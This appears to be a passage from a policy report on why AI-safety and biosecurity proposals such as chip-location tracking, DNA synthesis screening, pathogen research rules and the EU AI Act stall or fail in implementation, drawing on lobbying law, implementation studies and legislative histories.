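He cites Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, to show what political will could achieve. Greenblatt had guessed that a strong international agreement would cut the risk of an AI takeover from about 45 per cent to 7 per cent. Greenblatt later raised the lower figure to 19 per cent, which removed almost a third of the estimated benefit. These figures are all one forecaster's judgements.

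Segerie wants funders to pay several groups to deliver the same message, because politicians trust a warning more when they hear it from independent people. This is plausible but hard to test. The one repeated message in the state lobbying experiments had no effect, but the same lobbyist delivered it both times.

### From white paper to vote

Of the proposals that no one has carried through to a decision, chip tracking has come closest to adoption. Yonadav Shavit's 2023 paper *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* described how inspectors could check whether someone was using a large number of chips to train a powerful model. The Chip Security Act is narrower and would require checks that advanced AI chips sent abroad have not been smuggled to places such as China.

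The drafters of the Chip Security Act had to define the chips, the duties and the deadlines. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, compares the original text of May 2025 with the one that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026. The later text allows a year, instead of 180 days, before exported chips need a security mechanism, and stronger mechanisms might not become compulsory for about four years. It also lets the Commerce Department choose "periodic" audits, which a smuggler could prepare for unless they were unannounced. The longer deadlines are in the bill's text, but Rehman, who has no legal training, only assumes that industry pressure caused them.

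A bill also needs sponsors with influence over its subject. Senator Tom Cotton, who chairs the Intelligence Committee, introduced a bill on AI chip smuggling, and eight House members from both parties introduced a companion, according to Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025). The House sponsors included Bill Foster, a Democrat on the science committee, and John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of a committee on China.

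The sponsors tried to attach the measure to the annual defence bill to avoid waiting for a separate vote. In July, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (Office of Senator Banks, 2026) reported that the Senate version would probably include it. On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, signalled support for the chip measures, according to *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (Political Wire, 2026). By then, nearly 19 months after its introduction, the measure had still not become law.

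A proposal also needs a cost estimate. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* cites figures from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. Updating the chips' software might cost less than $1 million. The system would also need 100 to 500 servers at about $25,000 each a year, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. These figures exclude any sales Nvidia might lose if foreign customers distrusted tracked chips.

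The bill's coalition includes both people who worry about AI catastrophes and people who mainly worry about China. The CAIS Action Fund, an AI safety group, defends the bill in *The Chip Security Act*. Dorsey (2026) supports it in *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*, published on the website of the conservative Heritage Foundation. The White House's 2025 AI plan also recommended exploring location checks.

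Opponents argued that the technology might not work. In one proposed method, a server at a known place sends a signal to a chip, which returns a reply that proves its identity. No signal travels faster than light, so the delay sets a limit on the distance:

**maximum distance = speed of light × round-trip time ÷ 2**

If a server in Kuala Lumpur gets a reply from a chip within 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away and cannot be in Shenzhen, about 2,500 kilometres away. A slow reply is only weak evidence that the chip is far away, because the network may be busy.

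In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Foster says Nvidia's representatives told him in private, "yeah, of course we can do this" (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026). They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia has not confirmed his account.

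Opponents also fear that a tracking system would give hackers a way in. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy & Law compares it to the Clipper chip, a government-backed encryption device of the 1990s in which a researcher found a serious flaw. The CAIS Action Fund replies that the bill forbids backdoors and kill switches, but the passage it quotes says only that the bill does not *require* features such as a kill switch.

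Powerful sponsors backed chip tracking largely because it also served an aim they already had, keeping American chips out of China. Gaining their support meant narrowing the measure. It would reveal nothing about what developers are training inside the United States, which was a large part of the original reason for monitoring chips.

### Lobbying limits and the end of CAIP

American tax law makes lobbying harder to fund than research because it limits how much charities can lobby. A charity that chooses the fixed spending limits can spend 20 per cent of the first $500,000 of its annual budget on lobbying and smaller shares of the rest, up to a total of $1 million a year. A charity with a budget of $2 million could spend $250,000 on lobbying, with at most a quarter of that going to asking the public to contact legislators.

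Nonpartisan research does not count towards the lobbying limit, even if it reaches a firm conclusion, as long as it presents the facts fully enough for readers to judge for themselves. So a charity's researchers can write that one kind of rule works better than another, but urging a senator to support a particular draft generally counts as lobbying.

Non-profits known as 501(c)(4)s can lobby without these limits, but their donors get no tax deduction. If a deduction would save a donor 30 per cent, giving $100,000 to a research charity costs the donor the same as giving $70,000 to a lobbying group. Many foundations cannot easily give to such groups. The law therefore helps explain why researchers outnumber advocates, although the limits do not explain why a charity would do no lobbying at all.

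The Center for AI Policy (CAIP) lobbied openly and struggled to find donors. In 2025 Green-Lowe warned that it would have to shut within 30 days unless it raised more money. It soon closed for lack of funding, according to Transformer's *The moratorium fight continues*. CAIP's *AI Policy Weekly #77* reported that the staff finished a cost estimate for their model bill in their last normal week. The estimate was roughly $60 million a year for the government and $1 billion for the industry.

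In two years CAIP had held more than 400 meetings with congressional staff and persuaded three offices to change draft bills, though it is unknown how much those changes mattered. It had also hired too quickly and put some people in the wrong jobs, and disagreement about its direction contributed to two founding members leaving early. Some donors may have thought advocacy was too risky, while others may have wanted more of it but from a different group, and we can't tell from one closure which view was more common.

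### Would more advocates help?

One reader of the list of orphans objected that a healthy field should produce far more ideas than it turns into drafts. A few policies probably do most of the good, and others turn out to be useless or harmful, so it makes sense to discard many at each stage. The reader thought only three of the eleven were clearly good and worth pursuing first: the competition waiver, the hotline and chip monitoring.

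Green-Lowe accepted that the field might propose five to ten ideas for each one it drafts. He objected that it spent five to ten times as many hours proposing as drafting, and that nobody had the job of comparing the ideas and choosing which to promote. This is a good answer, but it changes the conclusion, because if most of the neglected ideas are not worth promoting, the field needs someone to choose among them before it needs many more lobbyists.

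Some proposals also depend on technical tools that are missing or unproven. A treaty limiting how powerful a model may become would need a reliable way to measure the model's abilities. Another reader doubted that today's safety tests would work on models that keep learning after release. Segerie replies that mandatory outside testing and incident reports would produce the data needed to show when tests stop working, and that companies will not volunteer this data.

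The reply works well for rules that collect information, such as the three-day incident rule, which needs no new invention. It works less well for a ban triggered at a certain level of danger, because a bad test could halt a safe model or pass a dangerous one. Foster's account of his talks with Nvidia suggests that officials should also be careful about taking a company's word that a tool is impossible.

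Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, worries that hasty rules will lock in the wrong approach. According to Segerie, Ball takes superintelligence fairly seriously but considers the American government incompetent and self-serving enough that light regulation is safer. Segerie answers that the two mainly disagree about the probability of catastrophe, and that if it is close to 50%, doing nothing is far more dangerous than a bad rule.

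A high probability of catastrophe is a good reply to complaints about the economic cost of rules. It does not settle the worry about bad rules, because a bad rule can block a better one. Suppose the risk is *p* a year, and acting now instead of waiting would cut it by a tenth two years sooner. The gain is two years of a tenth of *p*, or 0.2*p*. But suppose the early rule might also delay by five years a better one that would have cut the risk by half. The loss would be five years of the difference between a half and a tenth of *p*, or 2*p*. Acting early is worthwhile only if the chance of such a delay is below 10 per cent, whatever the size of *p*.

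The figures are invented, but they show why it matters how easily officials can correct a rule. Green-Lowe argues that an imperfect law protects people until it becomes obsolete, and that waiting for AI to stabilize is pointless because it is changing faster each year. CAIP's model bill would have created an office to keep the technical thresholds up to date, whereas only California's legislature can change the thresholds in SB 53.

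Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, also warns in his essay *On Pessimization* that when campaigners raise the alarm without a concrete request, frightened people may respond by joining the AI race, as the founders of OpenAI did. Segerie agrees that this can happen but says advocates now have many specific requests ready.

Having requests ready does not ensure that officials will choose them. After Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, Segerie saw Europe push harder for its own AI, while safety seemed to become even less of a priority. An official probably needs to hear the warning and the request together, as happens in ControlAI's briefings.

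Some groups make the opposite mistake and make a request without giving the reason for it. Segerie describes a joint submission from about ten organisations to an international consultation. Most of them had signed a public call for limits on dangerous AI, but the submission named no specific danger because they feared officials would dismiss it. CeSIA declined to sign and sent its own submission. A vague submission may get a first meeting, but officials who adopt a measure without understanding its purpose will find it hard to defend when a company asks them to weaken it.

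### Is biosecurity short of advocates too?

Biosecurity seems to have had a similar shortage a few years ago. In 2024 the only organisation listed as endorsing a congressional bill on DNA synthesis screening was CAIP, which worked mainly on AI. Support is much broader now, and the main obstacle for the current bill is a lack of time on Congress's agenda.

Other biosecurity proposals are stuck for different reasons. There is no agreed method for reviewing research projects for misuse, so more research should come before lobbying funders to conduct these reviews. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense had well-connected members to promote its proposals, but it still needed officials with the money and authority to finish the work.

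## Why adopted measures fail in practice

An adopted proposal can still change very little. *Implementation* (Pressman and Wildavsky, 1973), the classic account of this problem, studies a federal programme in Oakland, California. The programme set out in 1966 to create about 3,000 jobs, mainly for unemployed Black residents, by spending some $23 million on public works and business loans. The money was available, and nobody important opposed the plan. Three years later, the agency in charge had spent only about $3 million and created few of the jobs.

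Pressman and Wildavsky blamed the number of people who had to agree. If a programme needs *n* independent clearances and has probability *p* of getting each one, then:

**chance of success = pⁿ**

If a programme needs 20 clearances and has a 95 per cent chance of getting each one, its chance of getting them all is about 36 per cent. Pressman and Wildavsky counted 70 separate agreements that a programme in Oakland needed. At 95 per cent each, the chance of getting all 70 would be about 3 per cent.

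Many federal programmes work, although this reasoning implies that hardly any should. *Improbable Implementation* (Alexander, 2008) re-examines this paradox and notes that an earlier critic, Bowen, had already dropped the assumption that clearances are independent. Managers can ask again after a refusal, offer something in return, or settle several clearances in one negotiation. Early approvals can also make later ones more likely, because few officials want to be the last obstacle. The table starts from the same 20 clearances and uses invented assumptions.

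| What happens | Chance of getting all 20 |
|---|---|
| One attempt at each, with a 95 per cent chance | 36% |
| Bargaining reverses half of all refusals | 60% |
| After five approvals, the chance of each later one rises to 99 per cent | 67% |
| Managers bundle the 20 clearances into five negotiations | 77% |
| A second attempt after each refusal, again with a 95 per cent chance | 95% |

The last figure is too optimistic, because an official who has refused once will often refuse again. But the range shows that persistence and bargaining can matter more than the number of clearances.

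Clearances also take time, which the formula leaves out. Suppose each clearance takes a month, the clearances come one after another, and each refusal adds three months before the official gives in. The programme will eventually succeed, but it will take 23 months on average. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI was in force for less than 15 months. Clearances can also fail together, because a new president or a hiring freeze may affect every office that still has to act.

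### Cities that ignored their own trials

A measure that needs only one official's approval may still not be carried out. *Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption* (DellaVigna, Kim and Linos, 2024) followed up 73 randomised trials that 30 American cities ran in 67 departments between 2015 and 2019. The cities worked with a national "nudge unit", a team that tests small changes to government messages, such as a clearer reminder about an unpaid bill. They went on to use a tested message after only 27 per cent of the trials, even though the departments had chosen to take part and the changes were cheap.

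Cities were right not to adopt some of the other 73 per cent, because not every message worked. More worryingly, the strength of the evidence did little to predict which messages they kept. Collins (2024) points out in *The illusion of evidence-based nudges* that cities adopted 25 per cent of the messages whose trials had pointed to a negative effect, almost the same as the overall rate.

Whether a city adopted a tested message depended most on whether the message fitted an existing routine. Cities kept the new version about two-thirds of the time when the trial had changed a letter or email they already sent, but only about one time in eight when it had needed a new message. DellaVigna and colleagues favour inertia over the cost of printing and posting extra letters as the explanation, because they found the same pattern for electronic messages, which cost nothing more to send. Somebody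 has to remember to send a new letter, whereas a revised one goes out the next year by default. Both researchers and practitioners had expected the evidence to affect adoption more than it did.

The cities did not randomly assign trials to old and new messages, so other differences between the trials may explain part of the gap. Still, the finding gives people who draft rules on AI or biosecurity a practical reason to attach new duties to things organisations already do. For example, a university can change the list of approved DNA suppliers in its existing purchasing system with one decision, whereas a new review committee needs members, meetings and someone to run it.

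### Twenty years of American DNA screening policy

DNA synthesis screening shows how a widely supported measure can take decades to come into force. In 2002 scientists in New York reported building a working poliovirus from synthetic DNA. In 2006 a reporter for *The Guardian* invented a company and had a short piece of smallpox DNA delivered to a house in London. That December a federal advisory board recommended common screening standards and a rule that federally funded researchers buy only from suppliers that follow them. On the current timetable, such a rule will fully apply from October 2027, almost 21 years after the recommendation. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies*, a history by three researchers at RAND, helps explain the delay.

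The government at first issued voluntary guidance instead of using its authority to impose rules, because officials could update guidance more easily than a law and would not have to set up a regulator. The health department published the guidance in 2010, and it had no legal force even for researchers spending federal money. It asked suppliers to screen double-stranded DNA for dangerous stretches of 200 bases or more, but did not cover the shorter single strands that most suppliers sold. Suppliers asked for an official database of dangerous sequences, but the department declined, partly because scientists could not yet predict from a sequence alone whether it would be harmful.

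A 2015 report from the J. Craig Venter Institute found that most suppliers were following the voluntary guidance, but nobody had a firm duty to keep it up to date. The department had promised regular reviews, yet the first serious one began in 2018, stalled, restarted in August 2020 and produced a new version in October 2023. By then Canadian scientists had shown how to build horsepox, a large virus related to smallpox, from synthetic DNA. The new version was still voluntary, but it covered RNA, single-stranded DNA, sequences as short as 50 bases and benchtop DNA synthesizers.

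Biden's order on AI, signed on 30 October 2023, finally used the government's power as a funder by requiring agencies to make compliance with a screening framework a condition of research grants. The White House science office was to write the framework, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) was to work out technical specifications and ways to check compliance, and the Department of Homeland Security was to design stress tests.

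The science office published its framework in April 2024 and revised it that September. *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* describes a two-stage plan. From 26 April 2025, suppliers to federally funded researchers would screen sequences of 200 bases or more. From October 2026, they would screen for sequences of 50 bases and look for dangerous sequences that a customer had split into shorter pieces.

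This framework had authority but no independent enforcement, because suppliers certified themselves. NIST and the Department of Homeland Security had not yet delivered the specifications and stress tests when President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, not the government, kept the list of suppliers that had declared their compliance, so that researchers would know which ones they could buy from.

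### The framework's withdrawal and the missed deadlines

On 5 May 2025, nine days after the first stage was due to begin, Trump signed an order on the safety of biological research. It gave officials 90 days to revise or replace the framework and strengthen its enforcement, and until November to produce a strategy for covering research that receives no federal funding.

The order had more ambitious aims than the framework, but it left researchers unsure what to do in the meantime. The RAND history treats the framework as withdrawn from that day, while *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids*, a legal analysis, describes it as remaining in place until officials revised it. Some researchers told the RAND team that they thought the voluntary 2023 guidance still applied, while others believed the framework had cancelled it.

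In July 2025 the administration's AI Action Plan called for mandatory screening by suppliers to federally funded institutions, with enforcement instead of voluntary declarations. The plan confirmed that the White House still wanted the policy, but action plans cannot bind laboratories, and this one set no new date.

Both of the order's deadlines then passed. Hopkins reports that staff and budget cuts had stalled important biosecurity work at the health department. The order also set no penalty for lateness, and the old rule did not come back into force when officials missed the August deadline.

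The technology kept changing while officials worked. In October 2025 a team that included Microsoft and several DNA companies reported that AI tools could redesign dangerous proteins so that some screening software missed them. The team helped develop a software patch, and afterward only about 3 per cent of the dangerous orders got through. The patch came fairly quickly, but no federal body had the job of making every supplier install it.

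ARI, the advocacy group behind September's letter to the Senate, had warned in its *Recommendations to OSTP for Gene Synthesis Screening Framework* (2025) that "policy whiplash between administrations" could weaken the market incentives for suppliers to adopt screening. A supplier that prepared for April 2025 spent money that a rival saved by waiting, because the requirement vanished within days. If suppliers expect this to happen again, waiting becomes the better business decision.

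### Many bills and no statute

A law would be harder to reverse, and Congress has had several chances to pass one. Members introduced two bills on DNA screening in 2023, one in 2024 and one in 2025, though some of these dealt with standards rather than a duty to screen. The Cotton–Klobuchar bill of January 2026 goes further. According to *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech*, from the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, the bill would require every supplier selling to American customers to screen, and would enforce this with audits and test orders designed to get past the screening.

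In June 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter calling for such a law, together with Nobel laureates, security experts and leaders of American DNA manufacturers. The Foundation for American Innovation (FAI) helped to organise the letter and presents it in *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). Both chambers have companion bills, but neither bill has passed, and both will lapse when the new Congress meets in January. NTI suggests combining the bills and aiming for a law early in the new Congress.

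Hopkins and a co-author count 18 federal actions on screening from 2022 to early 2026, up from three between 2006 and 2018, and see this as momentum. But the count measures attention much better than implementation. Five of the 18 are bills that had not become law, two are letters from members of Congress, and most of the others are strategies, reports, announcements or instructions to agencies. Only the 2024 framework set out rules for people who buy DNA, and Trump's order halted it.

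A 2021 Maryland bill would have required suppliers to obtain a state certificate or pay up to $1,000 a day. The Maryland Tech Council opposed it, arguing in part that the subject needed federal regulation instead of a patchwork of state laws, and the sponsors withdrew it. Five years later, there is still no federal law that covers every supplier. California passed a milder law in 2022, which requires its state university system to adopt purchasing guidance that favours suppliers with safeguards. It may have passed partly because it relies on an existing purchasing process and needs no new regulator.

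### What the November policy fixes

The White House issued the replacement policy on 5 November 2026, 15 months after its deadline. It includes much of what the earlier versions lacked. NIST will write the standards, maintain the list of dangerous sequences and test the screening tools. According to *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, a guide from CITI Program, a company that trains research staff, the health department will keep a public list of approved suppliers, taking over that task from Johns Hopkins. New benchtop machines will have to refuse a job unless an approved screening tool has cleared it. A false claim of compliance can lead to prosecution under the law against defrauding the government, as well as the loss of funding described earlier.

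Coverage and money are still weak points. The policy states that its use for all orders should be encouraged, but provides no way to reach buyers who don't receive federal research funds. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by the journal *Science*, gives three specialists' reactions. Drew Endy of Stanford University welcomed the move from voluntary to verified screening, but said NIST had a great deal to do in a short time and might not get the money. Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology thought the policy would make misuse harder, but worried about people who spread short orders among several suppliers. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins noted that the new controls leave out the many benchtop machines already in use. The policy encourages manufacturers to buy back or replace these machines, but does not require it.

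The policy also sets a tight timetable, with only 340 days for the whole sequence. NIST has to write the standards and test the screening tools before suppliers can connect their ordering systems to an approved tool. The health department can then list those suppliers, and universities can change where they buy. A delay at NIST would hold up everyone else. A future president could also revise the policy, as Trump did with Biden's.

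### Britain, the European Union and New Zealand

Other governments have chosen different combinations of speed and force. The table draws on Hopkins and the RAND history.

| Place | Measure | Who has to screen | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Policy of November 2026, in full force from October 2027 | Suppliers to federally funded researchers | Loss of research funding, among others |
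| Britain | Guidance of October 2024 | Nobody, though it advises all suppliers and users | None |
| European Union | Biotech Act, proposed in December 2025 | Every business that makes or sells synthetic DNA in the EU | Up to 5 per cent of worldwide annual revenue |
| New Zealand | Gene Technology Bill | Private suppliers as well as public bodies | Left mostly to a regulator |

Britain's guidance resembles the American guidance of 2023, and suppliers can ignore both. The EU's proposal has the widest coverage, because it doesn't depend on who pays for the research. But it is not yet law, and each member state would carry out its own audits, so a careless supplier might look for a country with few inspectors. New Zealand's bill has stalled over its separate provisions on genetically modified organisms, which shows the danger of attaching a popular measure to a disputed one.

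In this case, an executive order may not be much faster than a statute. The American funding rule will take full effect four years after Biden's order. Hopkins expects the EU to adopt its act in 2027, less than two years after the proposal, though suppliers would then need time to comply.

### Rules on dangerous pathogen research

The rules on risky experiments followed a similar course. In May 2024 the White House published a policy on research that could be misused or could produce a pathogen able to cause a pandemic. It replaced several overlapping rules, including the 2017 review system, and gave universities a year to prepare. It was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, Trump's order on biological research suspended some of the riskiest work and gave officials 120 days to write a new policy, but they took more than 14 months.

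The U.S. Government published the replacement, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), on 20 July. It bans federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research, defined by seven outcomes, such as making an agent spread more easily or recreating an extinct one. The ban also covers mirror organisms. Jay Bhattacharya, director of the National Institutes of Health, wrote that some kinds of research are "too risky to pursue", according to Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026).

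Under the 2017 system, the department that paid for the research also reviewed it. The policy fixes this weakness by having a single independent body examine borderline projects, normally within 90 days. That body may also audit up to a quarter of the cases in which researchers declared that their work posed no such danger.

The policy's weak point is its definitions. The government will not fund an experiment that has a "substantial risk" of producing one of the seven outcomes with serious consequences for society, but after review it may fund one that "could potentially" produce them. The policy gives no number or test for telling these apart, yet researchers must decide in writing before applying. A researcher who fails to identify a dangerous project can lose up to five years of federal funding, so the safest choice is to report anything doubtful or avoid the subject. The epidemiologist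 Marc Lipsitch, who has long wanted stricter controls, said that implementation could range "from too permissive to too restrictive" (SEJ, *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*).

Agencies have until mid-January 2027 to publish guidance that could settle some of this. The 2025 suspension continues until they do so and the review body exists. 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026) reports that the suspension still covers 40 projects, about half of them related to tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. Late guidance on pathogens therefore keeps useful experiments on hold along with dangerous ones, whereas the late DNA screening rule left buyers free to use careless suppliers.

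Coverage again extends only as far as federal funding, and the policy acknowledges that the government needs a new statute to reach all privately funded work. The policy also exempts most purely computational research, including the use of software to design new biological agents, and calls for a group of agencies to monitor AI developments instead.

### The AI reporting rule

Biden's 2023 order also included the first US reporting requirement for frontier AI. It relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives presidents powers over industry for national defence. Developers had to tell the Commerce Department when they were training a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, how they protected its weights, and what their safety tests had found.

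The department started collecting information in early 2024 and that September proposed a permanent rule requiring quarterly reports. It had not finished the rule when Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. A finished rule would probably have taken longer to undo, but a hostile administration could still have withdrawn it. Critics had also questioned whether Congress intended a defence production law to be used this way. Only a new statute could have settled that question, and Congress did not pass one.

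DNA screening and AI reporting requirements began in the same executive order and lost their legal basis on the same day, but the White House brought back only screening, with stronger enforcement. Screening had support from both parties and from the companies that would have to do it. The government could also impose it as a condition of research grants, which frontier AI developers do not depend on. The reporting rule had become part of a partisan argument about whether Biden was over-regulating AI. Some of its content returned by other routes, including California's SB 53, but developers have no equivalent federal duty today.

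The order's more lasting product was the government's AI testing institute, which Biden's administration set up at NIST. The institute continued to test models under a new name. It had staff, working relationships with developers, and a purpose that the new administration could describe as its own.

### Delays to the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act is a statute, so no single leader could revoke it, but its implementation has fallen behind schedule. The Act came into force in August 2024, with its duties starting on different dates. Rules for "high-risk" uses, such as software that ranks job applicants or decides who gets a loan, were due to apply from August 2026. Companies needed technical standards to know what compliance meant, but the European standards bodies missed their deadline for writing them. Many national governments were also late in naming the authorities to enforce the rules.

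In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the AI Act's high-risk rules. The following May, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to move the main rules to December 2027, and those for AI built into already regulated products to August 2028. The missing standards made delay much easier to argue for, but they were not the only cause, since companies had also lobbied for more time.

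The Act's duties for developers of general-purpose models began on time, in August 2025. They matter more for catastrophic risk than the high-risk rules do, because developers of the most capable models must assess and reduce serious dangers and report serious incidents. The Commission gained the power to fine developers a year later. The code of practice that experts wrote to explain the duties came out about ten weeks late, in July 2025, but still before the duties began. Pressman and Wildavsky would have predicted that the high-risk rules would be the part delayed, since those rules need standards for many industries and working authorities in 27 countries, while a single European office supervises the small group of general-purpose model developers.

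Delaying a rule can sometimes be the better choice. Hopkins warns that screening mandates may become compliance exercises with little security value if nobody can reliably measure whether the screening works. Similarly, AI companies that must comply before standards exist may produce a lot of paperwork without changing their products. But a delay helps only if someone uses the time to write the standards and hire the inspectors. A fixed new date, like those in the May 2026 agreement, at least makes it harder to postpone a rule indefinitely by never finishing the preparations.

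### Measures that lasted

The Federal Select Agent Program controls who may hold the most dangerous pathogens and toxins in the United States. Congress created the first version in 1996, after a man with extremist links obtained plague bacteria by post, and strengthened it in 2002 after the anthrax letters. Laboratories must register and accept inspections, and their staff must pass security checks. The government can withdraw a registration or prosecute. The programme has continued under presidents of both parties, but it has not prevented every accident. In 2014 the CDC, one of the two agencies that run the programme, mishandled anthrax in its own laboratories.

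The oil-spill law that followed the *Exxon Valdez* disaster also lasted. It gave shipowners a long but fixed transition, until 2015, to stop using single-hulled tankers in American waters. A tax on oil supplies most of the money in its clean-up fund, so the fund does not depend on Congress voting it money each year. NIST's work on DNA screening has no comparable source of income, though a small fee on each DNA order could provide one.

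Some less formal measures have lasted. NIST led the American delegation that helped write an international standard for synthetic DNA, published in 2024, which includes screening for harmful sequences of 50 bases or more. The standard stayed in place when the US government withdrew its own framework, because no single government can cancel it. It also lasted partly because it requires less, being voluntary and covering only double-stranded DNA.

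These measures differ in strength, but each gave the work to a body that would continue after the original campaigners and politicians had moved on. The two American statutes also made compliance a routine, such as renewing a registration or passing a ship inspection, and companies that had paid to comply had little reason to want the rules repealed. This fits DellaVigna and colleagues' finding that changes in cities survived when they became part of something staff already did.

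Looking only at measures that lasted can mislead, however, because failed measures may have had the same features. The EU's high-risk rules had a statute, a regulator and large fines, and they were still delayed. Mistakes can also last when a measure is durable. A 2004 American law makes unauthorised work on the smallpox virus a serious crime, but defines the virus so loosely that it arguably includes the harmless relative used in the vaccine. The federal advisory board recommended repealing the law in 2006, but it is still in force.

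Legislators can reduce the risk of missed deadlines by deciding in advance what happens if an agency is late. In 1984 Congress told the Environmental Protection Agency to set treatment standards for hazardous waste, and provided that if the agency missed the final deadline, companies could no longer bury the waste on land. This gave industry a strong reason to want the standards finished, and the agency completed the last main group in May 1990, as the automatic ban was about to begin. The three-day incident rule could use a milder version, requiring developers to report in their own words if the agency had not published its reporting form by a set date.
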